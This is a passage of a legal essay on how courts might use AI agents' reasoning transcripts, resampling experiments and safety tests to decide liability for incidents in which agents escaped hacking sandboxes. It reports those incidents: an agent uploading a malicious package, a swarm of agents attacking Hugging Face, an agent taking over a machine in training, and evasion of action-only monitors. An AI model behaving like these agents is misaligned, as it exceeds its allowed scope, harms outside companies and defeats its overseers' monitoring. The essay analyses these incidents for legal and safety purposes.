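Part of that gap could be reasonable, because the fresh copies had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access. Suppose a careful person trusts such an instruction enough to put the odds of a simulation at 19 to 1, and then sees something three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to 19 to 3, so a simulation is still about 86 per cent likely. After three such signs the odds are 19 to 27, and the real internet is more likely. The signs should not count as fully independent, because a very good simulation might produce all of them together. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation. A court could call that reckless without deciding what the model believed.

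Anthropic also paused the transcripts at various points and questioned the model as if a person had interrupted the run. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged this. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers and in 27 per cent of answers that Anthropic described to it as private notes. When it conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the concession in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent.

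Those inconsistent answers are good evidence that the model's stated certainty was unreliable, but they do little to establish which answer was true. Anthropic found that the wording of its questions made a large difference, and some of them would draw an objection in court. For example, Anthropic told the internal research model that the model had explained away one side of the evidence, then asked whether that was biased. The model agreed at least partly every time, but language models often agree with whoever is questioning them. Investigators also can't always question the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not question it.

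The remaining method is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Anthropic used two tools for this. The first turns activations into a paragraph of plain English. In 44 (19 per cent) of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, this paragraph suggested that the environment was real. The second tool measures how closely activations resemble the pattern that usually comes before a particular word. In sentences about the simulation, it found patterns linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in 11.6 per cent of the places checked, against 8.2 per cent in a comparison set.

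Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state. The first tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, and some also have an innocent reading. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe a passage in which the model was writing out an argument. Before admitting such evidence, a judge would want to know how often the tool outputs "real" when a model is actually in a simulation.

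Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. AI graders did much of the counting for all these methods, so differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. The company also re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and found that stronger signs that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did.

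### Reasoning that models do not write down

A model may also leave out its reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release testing of new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

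The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

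Another test shows what a monitor can miss when it can't see a model's reasoning. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

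These findings should not weaken the Hugging Face transcripts much as evidence. They mostly concern newer models, and some of the tests involved explicit instructions to conceal, which nobody is known to have given OpenAI's agents. When a model could do little reasoning without writing it out, a transcript that never mentioned a limit was fair evidence that the model had not considered it. The findings matter more for future cases, because that inference gets weaker as models do more unwritten reasoning.

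### What the reasoning can prove

A court should give more weight to a model's admission than to its excuse. OpenAI's agents gained nothing by writing that Hugging Face was out of scope, whereas Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated gave it a reason to carry on. Courts already trust a person's damaging remarks more than convenient ones. The comparison is imperfect because a model has no lawsuit to fear, so a court should also check the model's words against its conduct. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its broken task, but another misconfiguration prevented it. Those attempts are better evidence of reluctance than anything it wrote in its reasoning.

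Anthropic's test of its own monitoring supports both views of written reasoning. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor, which flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50 per cent once Anthropic removed it. But in the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. The actions alone did not look suspicious. An expert witness should therefore analyse a transcript with and without the reasoning, and explain any difference.

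A model's written reasoning is most useful as evidence of the first fact, that someone set a limit. OpenAI's agents repeatedly described the limit correctly, so OpenAI had communicated it. In the Claude incidents, no prompt had said which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 per cent of the time, and it acknowledged having none only after a second question about who had granted it. Its reasoning is therefore better evidence that an instruction was missing than that the model defied one.

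The reasoning partly supports the third fact, that no person directed or permitted the crossing. The agents' stated reasons came from the test and from one another, and a human order to attack Hugging Face would probably have appeared in the hundreds of transcripts. But if a manager saw an earlier escape and let the tests continue, the model's reasoning wouldn't show it, so it can't rule out silent permission.

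A court should rely on server logs to establish the second fact, that the system crossed the limit. Mythos 5 wrote that it was not on the real internet when it was, so a judge who believed its reasoning would find that it had never left the exercise. The reasoning is little help with the fourth fact, except to show what an attentive reader could have noticed in time to stop the agent. It can be badly wrong about the fifth, whether the crossing caused the harm. When real security companies' scanners installed the malicious package, Mythos 5's reasoning described them as scripted actors.

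## Re-running the model with one thing changed

A victim who sues for damages must prove that the defendant's fault caused the harm. US courts usually begin with the but-for test, which is whether the harm would have happened anyway if the defendant had behaved properly. When an AI agent did the damage, an expert can sometimes answer this by an experiment that would be impossible with a human employee. A developer can restart the same model just before it went wrong, change one thing, and count how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

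### What the but-for test covers

Californian juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Under the standard instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the but-for test normally applies there too. The claimant has to name the specific act or omission. "OpenAI lost control of its agents" is too vague to test, but a court can test "OpenAI failed to tell its agents to leave other companies alone" by considering what would have happened if OpenAI had told them to.

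Some but-for questions can be answered without an experiment. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is hard to dispute, since a model with no connection can't upload anything. Similarly, if OpenAI had not resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have started.

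On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop an earlier run. A claimant would find that advice harder to use. OpenAI wiped that run's message board on 6 July and then launched new agents, so ending the June run might have changed nothing in July. The claimant would have to argue that stopping the June run would have made OpenAI examine the problem more closely, and re-running a model can't show how OpenAI's employees would have reacted.

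The number of agents also complicates the but-for test. About 700 took part in the attack, and if one had stopped, others would probably have carried on, so applying the test to one agent at a time would rule out every one of them as a cause. Courts have faced this problem in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house, and either fire would have been enough. They count both fires as causes. OpenAI also launched all 700 agents, so a court could ask what would have happened if OpenAI had launched none of them, or had closed the channel they shared.

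Experiments are most useful when the missing precaution would have worked only by changing the agent's behaviour, as with a clearer instruction or a command for giving up on a broken task.

### How resampling works

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same model can start from the same text and do different things. Resampling measures how often it does each of them. An expert would:

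1. obtain the exact version of the model that acted, with the settings and software it ran on;
2. restore the transcript to a chosen point, such as the last step before the agent left the sandbox;
3. make a second copy and change one thing in it, for instance by adding a sentence to the instructions;
4. run the model many times from each copy;
5. count how often it takes the harmful action in each set of runs.

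Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single transcript is not enough to show why a model acted. They studied test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, and resampled the text that followed particular sentences in the models' reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. A lawyer who presented such a sentence to a jury as the model's motive would overstate its importance.

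A restarted agent also needs something to respond to its commands. In some experiments, Anthropic sampled only the model's next step, so no response was needed. In longer ones, another Claude model made up each command's output. An AI grader then decided whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic resampled three of its four incidents. The table gives the main results, and the rates for Mythos 5 are approximate.

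| Model and moment | What Anthropic changed | Runs in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to uploading a malicious package | Nothing | 45 per cent |
| | Added clues that the internet was real | 45 per cent |
| | Stated outright that the server was on the public internet | None by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, facing a real company's website | Nothing | 69 per cent |
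| | Added a registration record showing a long-established business | 67 per cent |
| | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23 per cent |
| | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | None |
| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | Nothing | 94.5 per cent |
| | Replaced the company's name with a fictional one | 100 per cent |
| | Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real | None |

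With the clues, Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it was no less likely to continue. Only the outright statement stopped the upload, and even then the model looked for a simulated place to put the package in 22 per cent of runs. A claimant would therefore have a weak case on causation if they argued that Anthropic should have made the setting look more realistic, but a much stronger one if they argued that it should have told the model plainly where it was.

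A reminder of the rules also worked, but its effect weakened within a few steps. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the message came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90 per cent of runs. With one step in between, it stopped in 55 per cent, and with three steps, in 40 per cent. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents and calls it a "momentum effect".

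This makes it hard to say what a better original prompt would have achieved. A claimant would say that the prompts should have stated which systems were in scope. But Mythos 5 settled on its plan more than 60 actions after reading its prompt, and by then a line about scope might have had much less effect. On the other hand, the line might have worked better than a late reminder, because the model would have read it before it started to go wrong. To find out, an expert would have to run the task again from the beginning. The original runs took between 10 and 34 hours each, so 100 runs with the line and 100 without could take up to 6,800 hours of agent time, though a developer could run many of them at once.

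Proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which already treated it as real. The notice forbidding access cut the model's activity from 69 to 23 per cent of runs, and most of what remained was reading. More intrusive acts, such as changing data or trying to get around a login, fell from about 21 to 2 per cent. Anthropic's percentages all fit a count of 48 runs in each group. If that count is right, the 46-point fall, give or take about 18 points, is too large to be chance.

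The two changes that worked on Opus 4.7 would draw a court's attention to different parties. Anthropic or its testing partner could have written the operator's note. The notice would have come from the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, so a defendant might argue that the company was partly at fault for not having one. That argument deserves little sympathy, since people are protected from burglary whether or not they put a sign on the door, but the experiment would give it some factual support.

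The internal research model recognised a real company and stopped by itself, but when Anthropic restarted it from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of runs. A developer therefore couldn't use the original run to prove that its training had kept the model under control. The model might still have stopped later in the other runs. If every ten actions carried a separate 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have had a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 90 per cent chance within 400. If it kept following the reasoning that had led it to continue, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

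Anthropic changed the internal model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When restarted at the point where its target had shut down, the model quit within four steps in every run. When restarted later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten steps in 40 per cent of runs. This may be the most useful result for a claimant, because a way to quit is very easy to provide and, on this evidence, would probably have prevented the break-in.

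### Running the whole task again

Restarting a transcript halfway biases the result, because the transcript already contains the model's earlier misconduct and the model may continue it. Anthropic therefore also built new tasks that resembled the incidents and ran several models through them from the start. In one task, the agent had to capture a flag that it could reach only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity or breaking into another organisation.

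Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. With 150 runs each, chance alone can't explain a gap that wide. But some older models also had much lower rates than Mythos 5, including Opus 4.7 at 22 per cent, so the result suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless rather than that models are steadily improving.

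Anthropic used an AI "auditor" to run the scenario, and the auditor actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, so a court can't use those rates to estimate how often such incidents happen in practice. The comparison between models is more useful, because they all faced the same kind of auditor. It would help a claimant argue that, before connecting Mythos 5 to anything, Anthropic should have noticed that it was worse than the company's other models.

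Anthropic got different results from a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, in which earlier agents had left instructions on a message board. None of its commercial models, including Mythos 5, attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating in training leads to attacks like this one. It can't establish what caused OpenAI's agents to act, since they were different models facing a far more complicated system.

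A claimant may also blame the training itself, and Anthropic ran a version of that experiment too. It continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more exercises in respecting limits. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the new copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. That is fair evidence that the extra training would have helped. But the scores measure how a model reasons, so a claimant would still have to show that the new copy would have left PyPI alone.

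### Whether a safeguard would have stopped the attack

Both companies tested safeguards that they use in their products but had left off during the hacking tests. OpenAI created a new test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of these break-ins could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI also found that its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined.

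These admissions are valuable to a claimant. OpenAI's wish to measure the models' full abilities may explain why it removed a filter that blocks hacking. It is a much less convincing reason for leaving out the instructions, because telling an agent to stay within bounds need not make it worse at hacking its assigned target. The claimant would still want to know which model OpenAI used for the new test and how many runs the 100-fold figure is based on. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the software together, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

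A flag stops an attack only if someone or something acts on it, so a court would need to know whether the safeguard would have blocked the action automatically or only alerted an employee.

Even automatic blocking is hard to judge from a list of blocked actions. Anthropic found that a tool it sells for supervising coding agents would have refused 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and 7 per cent of the internal model's. In a small number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. The tool may therefore have been more effective against Opus 4.7, even though it would have refused a smaller share of its actions. Anthropic thinks the tool would have prevented harm in the Opus 4.7 incident and would have stopped Mythos 5 in most cases, but is less confident about the internal model.

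Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but only by preventing the test from running. They reacted to the test's instructions, before the model had done anything, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. A claimant who relied on the filters would in effect be arguing that Anthropic should not have run the exercise, and few judges would accept that testing a model's hacking ability is careless in itself. After the incidents, Anthropic built monitors that reliably catch this behaviour, so the jury would have to decide whether a careful developer would have had something like them beforehand.

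### From rates to a probability

A hypothetical case shows how a court might use such results. An agent crosses a limit and damages another company's database. The victim says the developer should have given the agent a clear warning. An expert restores the transcript to the point where the warning should have appeared, then runs the model 100 times as the developer configured it and 100 times with the warning added.

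| | Runs that cross the limit | Runs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| As configured | 90 | 10 |
| With a clear warning | 36 | 64 |

The warning lowers the rate by 54 percentage points. With 100 runs in each group, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true difference probably lies between 43 and 65 points.

The risk ratio is 90 divided by 36, or 2.5, so the agent was two and a half times as likely to cross the limit without the warning. The expert can use this ratio to calculate the excess share, the proportion of crossings that the warning would have prevented. It is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 per cent, which is 54 of the 90 crossings.

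US courts know this calculation from cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995, when the *Daubert* litigation returned to a federal appeals court, the judges applied California law and required the families to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. A risk ratio of 2 means an excess share of exactly half, so a higher ratio seems to make causation more likely than not. On that approach, the victim of the invented agent would win on causation, because the excess share is 60 per cent.

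The first problem is the sample size. The margin of error puts the risk ratio between about 1.9 and 3.3, and so the excess share between 48 and 69 per cent. The lower end is just short of what the victim needs. Unlike a drug trial, this experiment is easy to extend. If the expert did 400 runs of each version and got the same rates, the range for the excess share would narrow to 54 to 65 per cent.

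More runs wouldn't remove a second uncertainty, because the totals don't show which runs the warning would have changed. If the warning never causes a crossing, it prevents exactly 54 of the original 90, or 60 per cent. But a warning can cause a crossing, for example by mentioning a system that the agent would not otherwise have noticed. If it caused 10 new crossings and prevented 64 of the original ones, the totals would be the same, but the share prevented would be 71 per cent. So even if the crossing rates were known exactly, the share prevented could be anywhere from 60 to 71 per cent.

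The average may also be wrong for the run that did the damage. Suppose that in half the runs of each group the agent finds an administrator's password, and that the warning has little effect once it does. In those runs, 45 out of 50 cross without the warning and 36 out of 50 cross with it. In the other half, 45 out of 50 cross without the warning and none cross with it. The totals are still 90 and 36. But if the log records that the real agent had found the password, the warning would have prevented only 9 crossings in 45, or 20 per cent, and the victim should lose. If the agent had not found it, the warning would have prevented all 45. The expert should therefore look for features of the real run that affect the result before quoting an average.

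*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes a more direct way to answer the question for a single run. It assumes that the computer chooses each word in a standard way, by adding a random number to each candidate word's score and picking the highest total. An expert keeps random numbers that fit what the agent actually wrote and changes only the prompt, so the new run stays as close as possible to the old one. This is closer to the legal question than a fresh set of runs. But other ways of using randomness would produce the same overall rates and a different answer for the individual run, so the result depends partly on an assumption that an expert cannot verify from any log. The method also needs a model of how the outside systems would have responded.

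*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) identifies another difficulty with comparing runs word by word. An agent can express the same action in many different words, and a small change in wording can produce a completely different action. The paper proposes comparing high-level features of the agent's actions instead. For a court, the relevant feature would be something like "entered a system without permission", and the parties should agree on it before anyone counts how often it occurs. In the Opus 4.7 experiment, the notice reduced all activity against the company by 67 per cent, but intrusive acts by 90 per cent. A victim whose data the model had only read would need the first figure, while a victim whose records it had changed would prefer the second.

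### How re-runs can mislead

A re-run can estimate how often Mythos 5 would have published its malicious package, but it can't restore the outside world to its earlier state. In the real incident, a security company's scanner installed the package and leaked a password. Another AI model simulates the scanner's output in the re-run, so the results can't show how often a real scanner would have done the same. The claimant still needs the victim's own records to connect the upload to the damage.

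Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every model that did serious harm had first described its situation, correctly, as fake in some way. Outside the simulation, Mythos 5 had said the same about the real internet, so the simulation may reproduce that model's conditions fairly well, but it would poorly reproduce an incident in which the agent knew that everything was real.

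Suspicion can distort the result even if it affects both groups equally. Suppose it added 30 percentage points to each rate in the invented case. The true rates would then be 60 and 6 per cent, and the excess share would be 90 per cent rather than 60. Suspicion could also favour the developer, if a model behaved better because it thought someone was watching. An expert should repeat the experiment with more and less realistic settings to see whether the result changes.

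Experts can reach opposite conclusions from real results by changing different things. With Mythos 5, a defendant's expert could add realistic security certificates, find no effect and testify that nothing would have stopped the model. The claimant's expert could add one blunt sentence and testify that the upload was entirely preventable. The court should have the experiment test the precaution that the claimant says was missing, in the form that a careful developer would have used.

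It is also hard to change only one thing. *Why did my model do that?*, an account of investigations into models that cheated, deceived or deliberately underperformed, recommends altering the prompt or environment as by far the best way to check an explanation, but warns that it can be hard to know what an alteration really changes. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the internal model backed off in 5.5 per cent of runs when nothing was added to its reasoning, but in 14 per cent when Anthropic started that reasoning with a neutral sentence. Adding text seems to have had some effect regardless of its meaning. An expert should therefore always include a neutral change for comparison.

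Writing words into the model's own reasoning is especially risky. Macar and colleagues found that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions. They prefer to let the model write its own continuations and select those with the desired feature, so that the text is something the model would have produced. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the target was real, however, the internal model stopped every time. This is still weak evidence about what any precaution would have achieved, because a developer can't normally write an agent's thoughts during a task.

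Specialists can still disagree after doing all this. In an online discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, its authors and a critic argued over whether innocent explanations could fully account for OpenAI's o3 model underperforming on a maths test, and both sides had experiments to cite. A jury hearing two such experts would have little basis for choosing between them except the quality of their methods.

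The UK AI Security Institute identified 12 features of an environment that might lead agents into unsanctioned behaviour, varied them independently across many runs and several models, and estimated the effect of each. This design leaves less room for picking a convenient change. A court could ask for a smaller version, in which each side lists the changes it thinks relevant and a neutral expert runs all of them and reports every result. Agreeing in advance on the list, the number of runs and what counts as a crossing would also help the evidence withstand a challenge to its reliability.

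### Access to the original model

Re-running requires access to the model, and OpenAI has blocked access to the one that ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. It told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The investigators could read what the agents had done but could not restart one. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

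A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that the investigators apparently could not do any ablation experiments, which remove one factor to see what difference it makes. The criticism is fair for the main model. As a result, the METR report's explanations, such as the role of impossible tasks, rest on reading transcripts and comparing agents.

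OpenAI's statistics support the same explanation. In its tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had not been solved by any model. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. One of these tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. But agents with hard tasks also work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Comparing existing runs can't fully separate the two causes. OpenAI could separate them by giving the same model solvable and unsolvable versions of one task, with the same limit on its reasoning.

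Substituting a similar model is a poor solution. Anthropic placed nine models at the same point in the internal research model's transcript, just before it attacked its neighbours, and checked whether they would go ahead. Opus 4.6 declined about 85 per cent of the time, while Opus 5, a newer model that behaved better in most other tests, almost never declined. An expert could therefore get nearly any answer, depending on which substitute they chose. Re-running GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still available, could be informative, but only about the few attacking agents it powered.

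OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had broken into other companies, but it does not appear to have deleted the model. It reported moving the model's files to restricted storage and beginning to change the encryption keys. A judge could therefore order a supervised re-run on OpenAI's premises, on machines with no outside connection, with a neutral expert controlling the experiment. OpenAI would probably object that this was dangerous and would expose trade secrets. Both objections are serious, but they justify strict conditions rather than a refusal to order the re-run. If a developer had deleted the model, the court would have to turn to the rules on lost evidence.

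METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has given outsiders some access by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript, so an outside expert can now check where Anthropic restarted the model and suggest other changes to try. To run them properly, the expert would also need the version of Mythos 5 used in the test, which only Anthropic can supply. That version lacks the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds for its customers.

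## Earlier warnings, safety tests and the company's own statements

Re-running a model can show that a clear warning would have stopped it. Whether the developer was careless to leave out the warning depends on what the developer knew, or should have known, beforehand. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that general kind of harm. A claimant usually proves foreseeability by showing notice, meaning that information about the danger reached the company. The company has actual notice if someone there knew of the danger, and constructive notice if someone there would have known of it by taking ordinary care.

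California's courts don't require that the defendant foresaw the exact event, so nobody at OpenAI had to predict that agents would break into Hugging Face by uploading a booby-trapped dataset. Much of the argument will be about how broadly to describe the danger. California will say that hacking agents kept in a weak sandbox were bound to hack somebody, and OpenAI will say that the agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

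Negligence requires only constructive notice, but some claims require more. LASST has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. In California, a victim seeking punitive damages from a company must generally tie the wrongdoing to an officer, director or managing agent, so it matters how high in the company a warning reached. Knowledge may also matter to the state's nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous.

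### The warnings from May to July

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's warnings comes from its own technical report. A court would need to separate what the agents did from what staff noticed at the time, because OpenAI found some of the activity only when it investigated after the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff noticed then |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents that could not reach files they needed began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, the software service they shared | OpenAI reports nothing |
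| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Others used exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay there | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of Artifactory through a flaw nobody had known about, and scanned the research network | An alert on the 27th. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
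| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory crash | A second alert. Responders found an unauthorised user and signs of administrator-level compromise, and took the service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Staff had rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the known flaw |

The May notes are weak evidence that OpenAI had notice. One read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", which hardly suggests an attack on another company, and it is not clear that anyone at OpenAI saw it. Later that month, the internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not supposed to, which is much better evidence. The state should ask who was on that team and whom they told.

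The discovery on 5 July is the strongest of the warnings. By then OpenAI knew that agents in this same test had taken control of a service meant to restrict them. It restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI dates the agents' first connection to the internet after the rebuild to 00:06 UTC on 8 July (just after 5 p.m. on 7 July in San Francisco). The new barrier therefore lasted about a day at most after the hacking tests resumed.

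OpenAI says the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that responders had identified both the board and the agents' route into the network by 27 June. Presumably the information never reached the leaders. Their lack of knowledge would help OpenAI defend against LASST's claim and against punitive damages. It is a weak defence to negligence, because what the responders knew would generally count as the company's knowledge. OpenAI also has not said that its leaders were unaware of the administrator-level compromise.

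### Hindsight

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight distorts judgements of negligence. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of those deciding in advance, 24 per cent thought the precaution necessary, but 57 per cent of those who knew that a flood had followed thought the city negligent for not taking it. Monroy similarly warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable.

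The 27 June alert, for example, concerned agents scanning a network, which agents in a hacking test might well do. If the tool had raised 200 such alerts that year and the other 199 had been false alarms, the advice to let the run continue would look more reasonable. If OpenAI wants to argue this, it should produce any similar alerts from that year, and California should request them if OpenAI does not.

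But the hindsight argument works only if the signal was ambiguous, and by 5 July it no longer was. OpenAI can still argue that it repaired the flaw it had found and that the agents then escaped through a different, unknown one. A claimant would answer that the agents had already found one previously unknown flaw in Artifactory in June, so a careful developer would have expected them to look for another. OpenAI kept Artifactory in use, with restrictions, and did not remove it from the agents' environment until 20 July.

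OpenAI has a better argument about the kind of harm. The June compromise damaged its own systems, so OpenAI could say it had notice of a threat to itself but not to outsiders. The internet access in May weakens that argument, and so would proof that anyone at OpenAI knew before July that agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs including the misuse of third parties' resources. It is probably more important to find out when employees first learned of the misuse than to find more examples.

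### What safety tests prove

Developers test a model before release and usually publish some results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as break into software, and others measure what it tends to do, such as leave its assigned target when the task gets hard. Bad results of either kind help show that the developer knew or should have known about the risk. If a model scores high on a hacking test, the developer needs a strong sandbox. If a model tends to cheat, the developer should expect it to look for a way out of the sandbox.

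OpenAI knew about reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task as intended. It had studied the problem for about a decade and describes it as present in all current frontier language models. It is less clear that OpenAI knew how the model behind most of the attack was developing. In one training exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time but had no tool for setting the time. The agent found that its browser had unrestricted system access, used that access to take over the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found such cases when it reviewed training records after the attack. The behaviour had increased during one of the model's training runs.

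OpenAI had those records all along, but that doesn't prove actual notice. A claimant would have to argue that a careful developer would have read them in time. The claimant could point out that OpenAI already had tools for monitoring models' written reasoning, though it had mostly used them on internal coding work rather than research runs. OpenAI could reply that a training run produces far too much text to check, and the dispute would then be about how much automated checking was normal in the industry in early 2026.

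A clean test is weak proof that a developer had control. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of runs. Among 20,000 agents, that rate would still allow about 60 break-ins. The calculation also assumes that the real runs resemble the test. But the July runs had features that a test could easily lack, such as impossible tasks, very long working times and a channel through which agents encouraged each other. A system card for GPT-5.6 Sol would be little evidence about the research model, which was a different model.

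Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release tests did not reveal the problem behind its own incidents. In court, Anthropic could argue that it looked for the danger and did not find it, so the danger was not foreseeable. A claimant could argue that the tests were inadequate, citing Mythos 5's poor results in the simulated exercises that Anthropic built afterwards. The claimant's argument is stronger if those exercises used only techniques that were available before the incidents.

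A test that once worked can stop being informative. According to Webull, Anthropic said some of its most concrete tests of AI research ability had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and reported that models had misbehaved to finish difficult tasks. After a statement like that, a developer could not cite an old clean result to claim it had no warning.

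### The rules on statements, incidents and repairs

Three rules of evidence decide how much of this material a court would hear. California's versions apply to the state's suit and LASST's.

| Evidence | Federal rule | California Evidence Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party's own statements | 801(d)(2) | Sections 1220–1222 | The federal rule covers employees talking about their own work. California generally requires authority to speak for the company |
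| Other incidents | 404 | Section 1101 | Little |
| Later repairs | 407 | Section 1151 | The federal rule also covers product defects. California's does not apply to strict product liability |

The first rule lets opponents quote OpenAI's technical report against the company in either court system, because OpenAI published it in its own name. An on-call engineer's message might qualify only in federal court. In state court, California could still use the message to show that a warning had reached staff, because evidence offered for that purpose isn't hearsay. It could also try to have the message admitted as a business record.

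The rule applies only against the party that made the statement. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of "irreversible loss of control", but former employees no longer speak for the company. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman wrote that in February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI was founded, so it may show what he believed but cannot be a statement by OpenAI.

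The rule on other incidents stops a party from arguing that someone who was careless before was probably careless again. California, which blames OpenAI's culture of putting growth first, could use earlier lapses to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, but not simply to show that it is careless. To prove knowledge, the incidents need only be similar enough to have drawn attention to the risk, and the escape in May easily qualifies. Courts ask for closer similarity when a claimant uses other incidents to prove what caused this one. The rule concerns people's character, so it probably doesn't stop an expert from testifying that a particular model tends to break out of sandboxes.

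### Later repairs

Courts don't allow repairs made after a harm to be used as proof of negligence, so that defendants aren't punished for making things safer. This rule doesn't cover OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July, which came before the attack on Hugging Face, so California could use them to show that OpenAI knew its barrier had failed.

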